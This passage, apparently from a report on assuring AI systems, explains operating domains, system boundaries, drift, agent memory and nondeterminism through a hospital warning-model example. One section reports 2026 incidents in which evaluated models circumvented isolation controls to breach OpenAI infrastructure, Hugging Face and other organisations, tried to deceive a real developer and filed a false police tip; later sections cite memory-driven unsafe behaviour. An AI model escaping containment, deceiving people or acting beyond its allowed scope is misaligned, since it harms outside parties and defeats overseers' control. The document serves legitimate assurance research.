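An assessor can question a boundary only if somebody has written it down. The written description includes the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Road-vehicle standards call it the operational design domain. For example, a manufacturer might limit a self-driving car to motorways in daylight.

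Kang and Shaw list some of the assumptions behind a claim that such a car is unlikely to crash: the sensors are accurate, the steering works, the weather allows clear camera images and the driver is ready to take over. The car can check some of these itself, for instance by measuring image quality. It has more trouble checking whether the driver is paying attention.

The hospital's operating domain might cover adults on the three wards who have a blood-pressure reading less than four hours old, with at least one nurse for every ten patients at night. Software can check the patient's age, the ward and the time of the reading, and withhold the score if any of them falls outside the limits. The software may not have access to the staff rota, and even the rota won't show that a nurse has gone home ill. The hospital therefore needs another way to notice when night staffing falls below the limit.

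An operating domain lists conditions but doesn't specify which parts of the system the assurance case covers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "system-in-context" description that states what is inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is explicitly out of scope, and how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers. The environment includes things that the case relies on but does not assure.

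Barrett and colleagues use the worked example of RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write some of the code. The system boundary encloses the agent as configured, its permissions, the monitoring of its code and other activity, and changes to the robots that limit the damage if harmful code gets through. The environment includes the internet, the law, the company's corporate functions, the decision-maker, and Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it. The boundary therefore runs through the agent, because RobotCorp vouches for the model as it has configured it but relies on the model as supplied.

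A description for the hospital could follow the same plan:

- Inside the boundary are the current version of the model, the alert threshold, the connection to the patient record, the handsets and the nurses' response on the three wards.
- The environment contains the supplier's training process, the record company's software, the laboratory and the supply of agency nurses.
- Children, patients in intensive care and every use of the scores except alerting nurses are out of scope.
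- During the year, the hospital may move the threshold within a stated range. A new model version or record format suspends the claim until someone has repeated the tests.

Declaring something out of scope limits only the claims in the assurance case. The bed office can still read the scores, and the hospital is still accountable for the transfers that follow.

### Evaluations that reached outsiders

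In July 2026 two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models under evaluation had affected organisations that had no part in the tests. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that it was measuring the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had set up the test environment to be separate from its internal infrastructure and the public internet, but the models broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI also identified other affected third parties.

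Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had assumed that the tests would not reach real targets, but the evaluations were misconfigured.

More cases became public in October, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute had set Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a task on a simulated network, and the model tried to deceive a real software developer outside that network. Another Anthropic model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached the police.

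In Jackson's terms, the isolation of OpenAI's tests was an environment assertion, like the designers' assumption about landing gear at Warsaw. The circumstances of the landing made the Warsaw assumption false, whereas OpenAI's models helped to make the isolation assertion false by circumventing the controls meant to isolate them. An assurance case for a capable agent therefore can't treat containment as a fixed fact about the environment. Containment belongs inside the system boundary, and testers have to check it against the agent it is meant to contain.

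Some critics of the industry blame ordinary security lapses by the companies, which fits Kang and Shaw's view that the principles of engineering haven't changed. Richard and colleagues treat the July disclosures as symptoms of the wider problem that testing of the most advanced models is still largely ad hoc. Both can be right, since better security would have protected Hugging Face whether or not the testing method was sound.

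OpenAI's control did not extend as far as it had assumed, but this did not reduce its accountability. California has since sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court may reject these allegations, but if it upholds them, losing control of a system will have counted against the developer instead of excusing it.

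### Narrow and wide boundaries

A narrow boundary makes testing practical. If the hospital's case covers only the model, the supplier can run 10,000 old admissions through it in an afternoon and count the emergencies it would have flagged. But the case then leaves out slow responses, the bed office and the nurse who checks less often because her handset is silent.

A wider boundary includes those harms but increases the number of situations to test. Three wards, three shifts, four levels of staffing, two versions of the record software and three versions of the model make 216 combinations. If 50 patients deteriorate each month, the hospital sees about 600 in a year, an average of fewer than three per combination. That is too few to estimate a success rate for each one, and the record software or the model will probably have changed by the end of the year.

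A wide boundary can still be useful. Testers can vary one factor at a time, such as staffing, and combine the results if the factors don't interact much, although entanglement is a reason to expect that some will. The hospital can also observe the whole system without testing each combination, by counting the patients who reach intensive care too late, whatever the reason. This count can include harms that nobody predicted, but it doesn't identify which part of the system needs fixing, and it records harm only after it has happened.

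Selbst and colleagues accept that including every person and thing would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They therefore suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and making clear which parts are in focus. For the hospital, the obvious choice is the model and the nurse's response. The advice is less helpful when several social elements matter. A hospital could include nurse training, which it manages well, and treat night staffing as part of the environment to avoid drawing attention to embarrassing figures.

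### Nested boundaries with named owners

The hospital can draw more than one boundary. Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels, which are the model, the agent built around it with memory and tools, and the deployed system with its operators and their organisation. The hospital could write one case for the model, another for the alerting service with its handsets and its connection to the record, and a third for the wards that use the service. Each case can then use evidence suited to it. The hospital needs only old records to test the model, can check the service with test alerts, and needs drills and counts of late rescues to assess the wards.

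The next case out must either support each assumption of an inner case with evidence or include it as an assumption of its own. For example, the model's case depends on blood pressures arriving in the right units, and the service's case can support this with evidence that the service checks them. The service's case depends on nurses responding, and the wards' case can support this with measured response times.

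The evidence for an assumption can become outdated, and some assumptions reach the outermost assurance case with hardly any supporting evidence. Each assumption therefore needs a named owner, a check and a decision about what happens if the check fails. The entries below are invented.

| Assumption | Owner | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressures arrive in the expected format and units. | Records manager | Automatic check of every reading | Scores stop, and nurses score patients by hand. |
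| A nurse can reach the patient within ten minutes of an alert. | Senior nurse on each ward | Weekly review of response times | The ward gets extra staff or takes fewer patients. |
| The supplier is still running the version that the hospital tested. | Contracts manager | Daily comparison of version numbers | The hospital restores the old version or repeats the tests. |
| Only the three wards use the scores. | Head of data | Monthly review of who has access | The new user loses access until someone has assessed the use. |

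Richard and colleagues make a similar proposal for uncertainty that testing can't remove. They want organisations to set conditions under which evidence expires and to assign responsibility for what remains unknown. They looked for mechanisms in fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, but note that these mechanisms are untested for agents in military command.

This approach resolves part of the dilemma, because the hospital can consider the wider harms while keeping the tests at each level to a manageable size. It also helps with things outside the hospital's control. For example, the records manager can't prevent the record company from changing a field, but she can detect the change and stop the scores before nurses rely on them.

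Success at every level doesn't guarantee that the whole system will work. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model in a combination can make the combination less accurate if the improved model's remaining errors coincide more often with the other models' errors. Richard and colleagues expect some behaviour to appear only when agents and operators work together. The wards' case therefore needs its own evidence, beyond the combined results from the model and the service.

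Naming an owner for an assumption achieves little if that person has no authority to act when it fails. A senior nurse who cannot hire staff or close beds can only report that the ten-minute assumption has failed, perhaps every night, and the hospital would be recording the danger without reducing it.

People also can't own an assumption that nobody has noticed. An access review might reveal the bed office, but it wouldn't reveal a manager who copies the scores into a spreadsheet and emails it to colleagues. Outsiders are in an even weaker position when they don't know about a system. Hugging Face couldn't check whether a test was isolated when it didn't know the test was running, so that assumption needed an owner at OpenAI.

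## How behaviour changes after approval

Every day, the hospital's contracts manager checks that the supplier is still running the version of the warning model that the hospital tested. This check detects a new model if it has a new version number. It misses most other changes, because the version number identifies only the software, and behaviour also depends on settings, stored notes, patients and nurses.

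Such checks assume that a test result stays informative about a system until somebody declares a change to it. Richard and colleagues call this assumption "evidence currency". Drift is any change over time in inputs, behaviour or context that makes earlier evidence less informative. It undermines the assumption because it can happen without anybody declaring a change.

### Six routes of change

| Route | Example at the hospital | Who can see it | Does a version number record it? |
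|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the operator | The hospital's data team retrains the model on its own patients. | The data team, and the wards if the team tells them | Yes, if the team numbers every retrained model |
| A supplier's update | The supplier replaces the model behind the same connection. | The supplier, and the hospital only through a notice or its own tests | In the supplier's records, but the name that the hospital uses may stay the same |
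| Changed prompts, tools or settings | Somebody rewrites an agent's instructions or lets it order X-rays. | Whoever made the change | Only if the number covers the configuration as well as the model |
| Accumulated memory | An agent keeps notes on patients and staff and consults them later. | Anyone with access to the notes, though reading them doesn't reveal their effect | No |
| Learning in service | The model adjusts its own weights after each patient. | Whoever logs the weights, usually the supplier | Only if the software saves and numbers each state |
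| Change in the environment or in users | A ward admits frailer patients, or nurses start to ignore alerts at night. | Ward staff first, and the supplier perhaps never | No |

Some changes in a model's environment do more damage than others. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answers don't, from semantic shift, in which the right answers change too. A well-trained diagnostic model may cope with frailer patients if the same signs still mean the same thing, but it can't cope by itself when doctors change how they define the illness.

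In 2016 international guidelines redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, based on organ failure instead of signs of inflammation. This changed the correct answers for sepsis models, even though their software stayed the same. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

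Flehmig and colleagues think agents may handle semantic shift better than older models, which need retraining. An agent could, for instance, read the new guideline. But they warn that current adaptation methods are poor enough to make agents unreliable. Their analysis is conceptual, and they tested neither claim experimentally.

### Adapting and merely changing

A system can change without adapting to anything. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) defines adaptation separately from change, using pairs of environments and goals. A system can adapt to a set of these pairs if it meets each goal in its paired environment. A second system is at least as adaptive as the first if it can adapt to every set that the first can.

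Because the definition depends only on results, a frozen model that meets its targets on all three wards counts as more adaptive than one that retrains every night but meets them on only two.

Suppose the supplier's old version meets the targets on the surgical and general wards but fails on the ward for older people. The new version meets them on the surgical ward and the ward for older people but fails on the general ward. Neither version is at least as adaptive as the other, even if the average score has risen. To count as an adaptation, the new version would have had to keep meeting the targets on both the surgical and general wards.

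That is a strict standard, since no gain elsewhere can make up for doing worse on one ward. A hospital might sensibly accept a small loss on one ward for a large gain on another. Gabor and colleagues offer a variant that adds performance scores, but it also requires the new system to do at least as well everywhere. No one can check every possible environment, so in practice a hospital can apply the definition only to the conditions it has tested.

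Under one definition, a system is self-adaptive if it produces its own successors and each is at least as adaptive as the one before. A system that never changes satisfies this trivially, so the interesting cases are those in which each successor is strictly more adaptive than the last. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, defines a self-adaptive system as one that changes its own behaviour while running to achieve its objectives under uncertainty. One part of the system does the work, and another monitors and adjusts that part. She warns that an adjustment made for one goal may harm others, and that small harms can add up until the system has moved well away from what its owners wanted.

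By either definition, an agent that has gathered six months of notes has changed, but somebody still has to show that it has adapted.

### Obligations for a self-adjusting system

Shaw (2025), in *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems*, uses control theory to work out what the designer of an adaptive system ought to show. The system must be controllable (it can reach its target), stable (its adjustments move it towards the target) and robust (outside disturbances do not upset this process).

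Suppose the hospital adds a program that resets the alert threshold every night, aiming for four false alarms per nurse per shift. Raising the threshold by one point removes two false alarms. The program could meet this target if it were the only one, because a high enough threshold silences nearly every alert. But the hospital also wants the model to flag 80 per cent of emergency transfers, and there may be no threshold that achieves both.

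Stability depends on the size of the adjustments. Suppose a ward has eight false alarms per nurse, four too many. If the program raises the threshold by half a point for each excess alarm, it adds two points and the alarms fall to four the next day. If it adds a full point for each, it adds four points and the alarms fall to zero. That is four too few, so the following night the program lowers the threshold by four points and the alarms return to eight. The ward then keeps alternating between eight false alarms and none, although the program follows its rule correctly every night.

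A flu outbreak would test the program's robustness. More patients would have abnormal readings, so false alarms would rise and the program would raise the threshold to reduce them. It might meet its target of four while missing more of the patients who needed help.

Shaw also wants designers to ask how well the measurement they track reflects the real state of the process. The program counts a false alarm when a nurse records that the patient was well. If tired nurses stop recording, the count falls, so the program lowers the threshold and sends them more alerts.

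Control engineers can prove such properties for simple relations, but Shaw accepts that the relations in modern adaptive software are too complex to analyse completely. She therefore presents her obligations as claims for designers to argue for, without supplying a proof. She adds that the usual development methods don't prompt designers to address these questions.

### When predictions alter the outcomes

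Retraining can create an unintended feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a customer has a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative because acting on them changes the outcome. When the bank retrains its model on those outcomes, the model learns partly from the effects of the bank's earlier decisions.

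To illustrate how the loop can behave, suppose the average outcome is 10 plus 0.5 times the last prediction, and each round of retraining sets the new prediction to the latest average. The second column of figures uses 1.2 instead of 0.5. Both columns start from a prediction of zero.

| Round of retraining | Outcome = 10 + 0.5 × last prediction | Outcome = 10 + 1.2 × last prediction |
|---|---|---|
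| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.68 |
| Eventually | Settles at 20 | Never settles |

With 0.5, each step is half the size of the previous one, and the predictions settle at 20 because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The predictions diverge with 1.2, because each step is 1.2 times the size of the previous one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version, in which repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β and can fail to converge if ε is at or above that threshold. Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move per unit of change in the model, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the training error curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1, and the two columns of the table fall on either side of it.

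A good warning model leads people to prevent what it predicts. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and each version fits its training data perfectly but fails in use. In the hospital, this could happen with a group of patients who deteriorate unless a nurse comes early. The first model flags them, nurses come, and they stay well. The records now show the group as safe, so the next model doesn't flag them, and they deteriorate. The model after that flags them again.

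A model can also stabilise on a bad result. A model is stable when it fits the outcomes it helps to produce, so a bank could settle on interest rates at which many customers default, exactly as predicted. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same pattern of outcomes. But the flu season and the staff rota would keep changing the hospital's outcomes even if its retraining had converged.

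### How far frozen models drift

Freezing a model breaks the retraining loop, but changes in the world can still affect the model's performance. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by testing four standard types of model on 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance, for a total of 128 model-dataset pairs. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair. In each deployment, they trained the model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on later data, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training.

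The study found degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs of models and datasets, even though the datasets were chosen to avoid abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted. That figure includes mild cases. Some models worsened slowly, while others held steady for a year and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors grew, which an average would have hidden.

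Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can't fully explain this ageing. But a frozen model doesn't get worse on data that are statistically the same as before, so something in the data must have changed, even if only the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the change may be too subtle to notice by looking at the data and may harm one model but not another.

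Clinical studies show that whether a model seems to get worse over time can depend on how its performance is measured. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its developers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. It continued to rank patients well. Its score on the usual measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 in the simulation. But the average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022. Part of this rise may be because models do unusually well on the data they were trained on.

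Both results can be true if, for example, every patient's chance of admission rises by ten percentage points, from an average of 20 per cent to 30. A model that has not been updated still puts the patients in the right order, but it predicts 20 beds for 100 patients when they need 30. The hospital's warning model could fail in the same way, because its fixed threshold could produce too many alerts or too few while its ranking looked as good as before.

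Retraining helped in the simulation, but retraining every three months instead of every six did not improve the ranking score (0.892 against 0.893). *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.113 with retraining and 0.123 without. These differences are modest, and whether they matter depends on how the hospital uses the predictions.

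Both studies replayed old records, so nobody had acted on the predictions and performative effects couldn't appear. There is less evidence from live use. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, an editorial, cites work at Vanderbilt University Medical Center on two models in its working record system, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour. The models drifted in different patterns, which suggests that a hospital can't use one retraining schedule for all its models. There is little research to help hospitals choose these schedules. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining and gives researchers credit mainly for building new models.

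### Updates behind an unchanged name

A supplier can change a language model's behaviour for every customer at once. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

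The fall probably reflects a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt rather than a collapse in mathematical ability. The June version called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50 per cent on such a list. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent. For a customer whose software relied on the old response to the prompt, the practical damage was the same either way. ChatLog, a project that Chen and colleagues cite, tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found smaller changes, mostly below 5 per cent.

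The comparison was possible because OpenAI had kept both dated versions available. Customers who use a general model name, which the supplier can switch to newer models, have no such record. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests in which chatbots' responses to users who showed signs of delusional thinking differed dramatically between mid-August and early October 2025, under the same model name. For GPT-5, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. The paper concludes that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. This goes too far, because old test results still describe the old model and provide a baseline for detecting the change.

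Customers also need a way to tell a real change from noise, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared two samples from an unchanged model, where any difference the method reported would be noise. He then created drift of known strength by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful.

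Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when up to three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier tests had missed, without altering the model's weights. Kaplan used two small models and caused the drift on purpose, so his results don't show how often suppliers' ordinary updates have this effect.

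### What memory does to an agent

An agent usually remembers by saving notes as it works. When a new task arrives, the software finds notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the request. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes such memory as a standard part of agents in commercial use, and describes its main danger as the chance that one wrong note can return in task after task.

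An agent's notes can go wrong even without an attacker. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how notes lose detail when they are summarised repeatedly. In the hospital, "Mrs Khan asks not to be woken for routine readings while she is stable" might become "Mrs Khan asks not to be woken", and later "avoid waking patients". An agent can also save an awkward workaround as its normal method, or drift away from its original instructions as biased notes accumulate.

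Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether remembered preferences affect actions to which they are irrelevant. For example, an agent that remembers a manager's wish to save money might request a cheaper, less informative blood test for a patient in danger. They built 105 scenarios in seven professional fields and tested eight models. With neutral memories, the models chose worse settings for their tools at rates of 0.05 to 0.12. With memories of traits such as impatience or thrift, the rates were 0.38 to 0.83. All eight models were vulnerable, but the rates don't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary work, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined the scenarios to provoke it. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

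Memory can also weaken an agent's refusal to do harm. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents behaved unsafely only when they could draw on records of past successes and failures. The researchers wrote some of those records by hand, so the result is less informative about normal use. In another experiment, an agent's safety stayed stable over many rounds of experience and then collapsed at round 60, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

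### An unchanged version with a fuller memory

Suppose the hospital's supplier has replaced the warning model with an agent. The hospital tested the agent in January with an empty memory and approved it. By July, nobody has changed the weights, the prompt or the tools, but the agent has saved 4,000 notes to its memory. The hospital has to decide whether its approval still covers the agent.

The supplier can argue that an agent's approval still holds when only its memory has changed. The agent's output is y = f(w, m, x), where w is its weights, m is its memory and x is the case in front of it. Only m has changed since approval. Patient records also grow every day, and nobody asks for a new approval when they do.

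The comparison with patient records is weak, because the agent writes its own notes and may carry a conclusion from one patient to the next. The ship-tracking agent in Richard and colleagues' scenario raises the same problem. When the watch changes, the agent passes on its own inferences mixed with observations, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. The agent's version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing its memory would restore the tested system but remove the continuity the navy wanted.

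In the formula, the January tests covered many values of x but only one value of m, an empty memory. They are good evidence about the agent with an empty memory, but the agent on the wards no longer has one. That gap in the evidence remains whether or not July's agent is, in some deeper sense, "the same system".

Hospitals can let nurses learn for years without examining them again after every shift because they know from long experience how trained nurses usually develop, and because colleagues notice when one picks up a bad habit. Nobody has comparable experience with agents that have worked for years, and the collapse at round 60 is a reason not to assume that they change gradually.

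Gabor and colleagues' definition suggests a practical test, in which the hospital copies the agent's July memory into a test system and repeats January's trials. If the agent still meets every target it met in January, the approval can stand for those conditions. If it fails on one ward, the approval no longer covers that ward, even if the agent has improved elsewhere. The agent on the wards continues to save notes, so the test result starts to go out of date immediately.

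The hospital could instead have approved a range of memories in January, with limits on what the agent may store, for how long and about whom, and tested the agent with memories at the edges of that range. The approval would then still cover the agent in July, as long as its notes stayed within the limits. This works for a memory with a few fixed fields. It's much harder with free-text notes, because a sentence such as "avoid waking patients" can meet every limit on length and age and still change how the agent treats a whole ward.

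If a second hospital approved the same agent in January, its copy will have different notes by July. The two copies may then give different advice about the same patient, although both contracts managers will see the same version number.

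## What can be predicted

Two copies of the hospital's agent can give different advice about the same patient because they have saved different notes. A single copy's advice can also vary from one attempt to the next, even if somebody wipes its memory before each one. Doctors might call both cases unpredictable. That word covers at least four properties, and a system can have some without the others.

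| Property | Meaning | How the hospital could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input, software, settings and hardware conditions always produce the same output. | The supplier fixes all of them and repeats the calculation. |
| Repeatability | Users who run the system again, controlling only what users can control, get the same output. | A nurse submits the same record ten times. |
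| Known error rate | Over many cases of a stated kind, the share of wrong outputs stays close to a measured value. | An analyst counts the missed patients among several hundred who deteriorated. |
| Understanding | Somebody can explain an output well enough to say how a changed input would alter it. | An engineer forecasts the effect of new blood-pressure monitors before anyone installs them. |

Determinism alone doesn't make a system predictable. If we start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x), no step is random, but after ten rounds a start of 0.300 gives about 0.04 and a start of 0.301 gives about 0.62. Somebody who knows the rule exactly but can measure the start only to two decimal places can't forecast the tenth result.

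The overall result of many events can be predictable even when each single event is not. Nobody can reliably call one toss of a fair coin, but 1,000 tosses give between 469 and 531 heads about 95 per cent of the time. Language models can behave similarly. In an experiment in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times from the same prompt. The test cases could differ between runs, but the success rate was close to 96 per cent each time. Three runs are too few to estimate how often an unusually bad run would occur.

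An error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of request and succeed 80 per cent of the time overall. One always succeeds on eight kinds and always fails on the other two, while the other succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every kind. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task over repeated runs, and average the result over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. The hospital could use the first agent and give the two bad kinds of request to a nurse, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. (An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.)

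The second agent would be easier to use if it could signal when it was likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues use the word "predictability" only for this ability. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence, for instance, should be right 80 per cent of the time. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

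Understanding how a system works matters most when conditions change. An engineer who knows how Jackson's lift works can calculate in advance where a worn brake will stop the car, but the hospital's detection rate can't be used to calculate what will happen with new monitors. Sifakis (2018) writes in *System Design in the Era of IoT* that engineers of physical systems have theories for predicting how a design will behave, and he doubts that an equally good theory could exist for computing systems. Prediction is even harder for the most advanced AI models. Richard and colleagues note that developers can't interpret these models' internal mechanisms, so they mainly have to observe how the models respond to chosen inputs.

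### The same question ten times

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature set to zero and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

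The instability varied greatly between tasks. When GPT-4o had to work out the order of three objects, it chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6 per cent of the questions. On college mathematics, it did so for only half the questions. It answered 88 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly in at least one run, but only 44 per cent correctly in every run. Longer outputs tended to be less stable.

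Those models are now old, but the main cause is how suppliers run models. Atil and colleagues got identical results every time they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that rounds to three significant figures calculates 1.00 + 0.004 as 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.01.

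Suppliers save money by processing several customers' requests in one batch. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, fast software chooses the order in which it adds numbers according to the shape of the calculation, so a request can produce slightly different scores in a batch than it would alone. If the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can reverse their order. The nurse's answer may therefore depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same time.

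In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one case, two answers diverged where "have" had a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent in one run, but "know" was more probable in another. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the answers then became more different.

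In the worst case, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation on the competition disappeared when the model ran with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

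Higher precision takes more computing resources, and remedies that use less have limits. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware and found that 49 to 100 per cent of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and task. They recalculated the final scores at higher precision only when the top two were close. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

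Users may also be unaware of some of the inputs. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines systems that put the current date into hidden instructions. A nurse who asks such a system the same question on Monday and Tuesday unknowingly gives the model two different inputs. When the researchers held the date fixed, the model returned identical outputs in repeated runs. The paper therefore describes language models as technically deterministic and suggests the term "practical non-determinism" for what users experience.

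For the hospital, repeatability would be most useful after an accident, when investigators want to reproduce what the agent did. It wouldn't make an accident less likely, since a repeatable model can give the same wrong answer every time. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a controlled process doesn't need identical model outputs, as long as the variation doesn't change the official state of the process. The wording of a hospital alert could vary without harm if the decision to send it stayed the same. GPT-4o's mathematics results are a reason to check that the decision does stay the same, because the model's chosen answers changed as well as its wording.

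### From one answer to a hundred steps

An agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps, tool uses and intermediate results by which it carries out a task. Small failure rates matter more in a trajectory because one bad step can spoil the rest. If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 99 per cent per step, an agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

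| Success per step | All of 10 steps succeed | All of 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Atil and colleagues make the same calculation for a dialogue system that depends on four classifiers in a row. If each is 95 per cent stable, the expected performance is about 81 per cent, before counting the classifiers' mistakes on new inputs.

Real steps are rarely independent. If the hospital knows only that each of 100 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of completing the task could be anything from 0 to 99 per cent. It is 99 per cent if one task in every hundred contains all the failures, and zero if every task contains exactly one. A more realistic mixture lies in between. Suppose half the patients are routine, with 99.9 per cent success per step, and half are difficult, with 98.1 per cent. The average per step is still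 99 per cent, but the agent completes about 53 per cent of tasks instead of the 37 per cent expected if all steps were independent.

Correlation can also make the hospital's estimate too optimistic. Testers often test a step by giving the agent correct inputs, which it may not have after an earlier mistake. If it opens the wrong Mrs Khan's record at step 3, it can carry out the next 97 steps flawlessly and still book a scan for the wrong woman. Richard and colleagues also warn that correlated errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is. The hospital learns less from ten trials on each of ten patients than from one trial on each of a hundred.

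If the agent notices and repairs half its errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, and it completes 61 per cent of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90 per cent. However, an agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't recognise, and some mistakes, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, can't be undone. The hospital therefore can't infer the reliability of a long task from the success rate per step alone, and has to run the whole task many times on different patients.

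### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate, on average once every D kilometres, and its failures are independent. The chance that it drives n kilometres without failing is e^(−n/D). Testers who see no failures want to conclude that the true rate is no worse than one per D kilometres. At 95 per cent confidence, they need to drive far enough that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

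e^(−n/D) = 0.05, so n = D × ln 20 ≈ 3D

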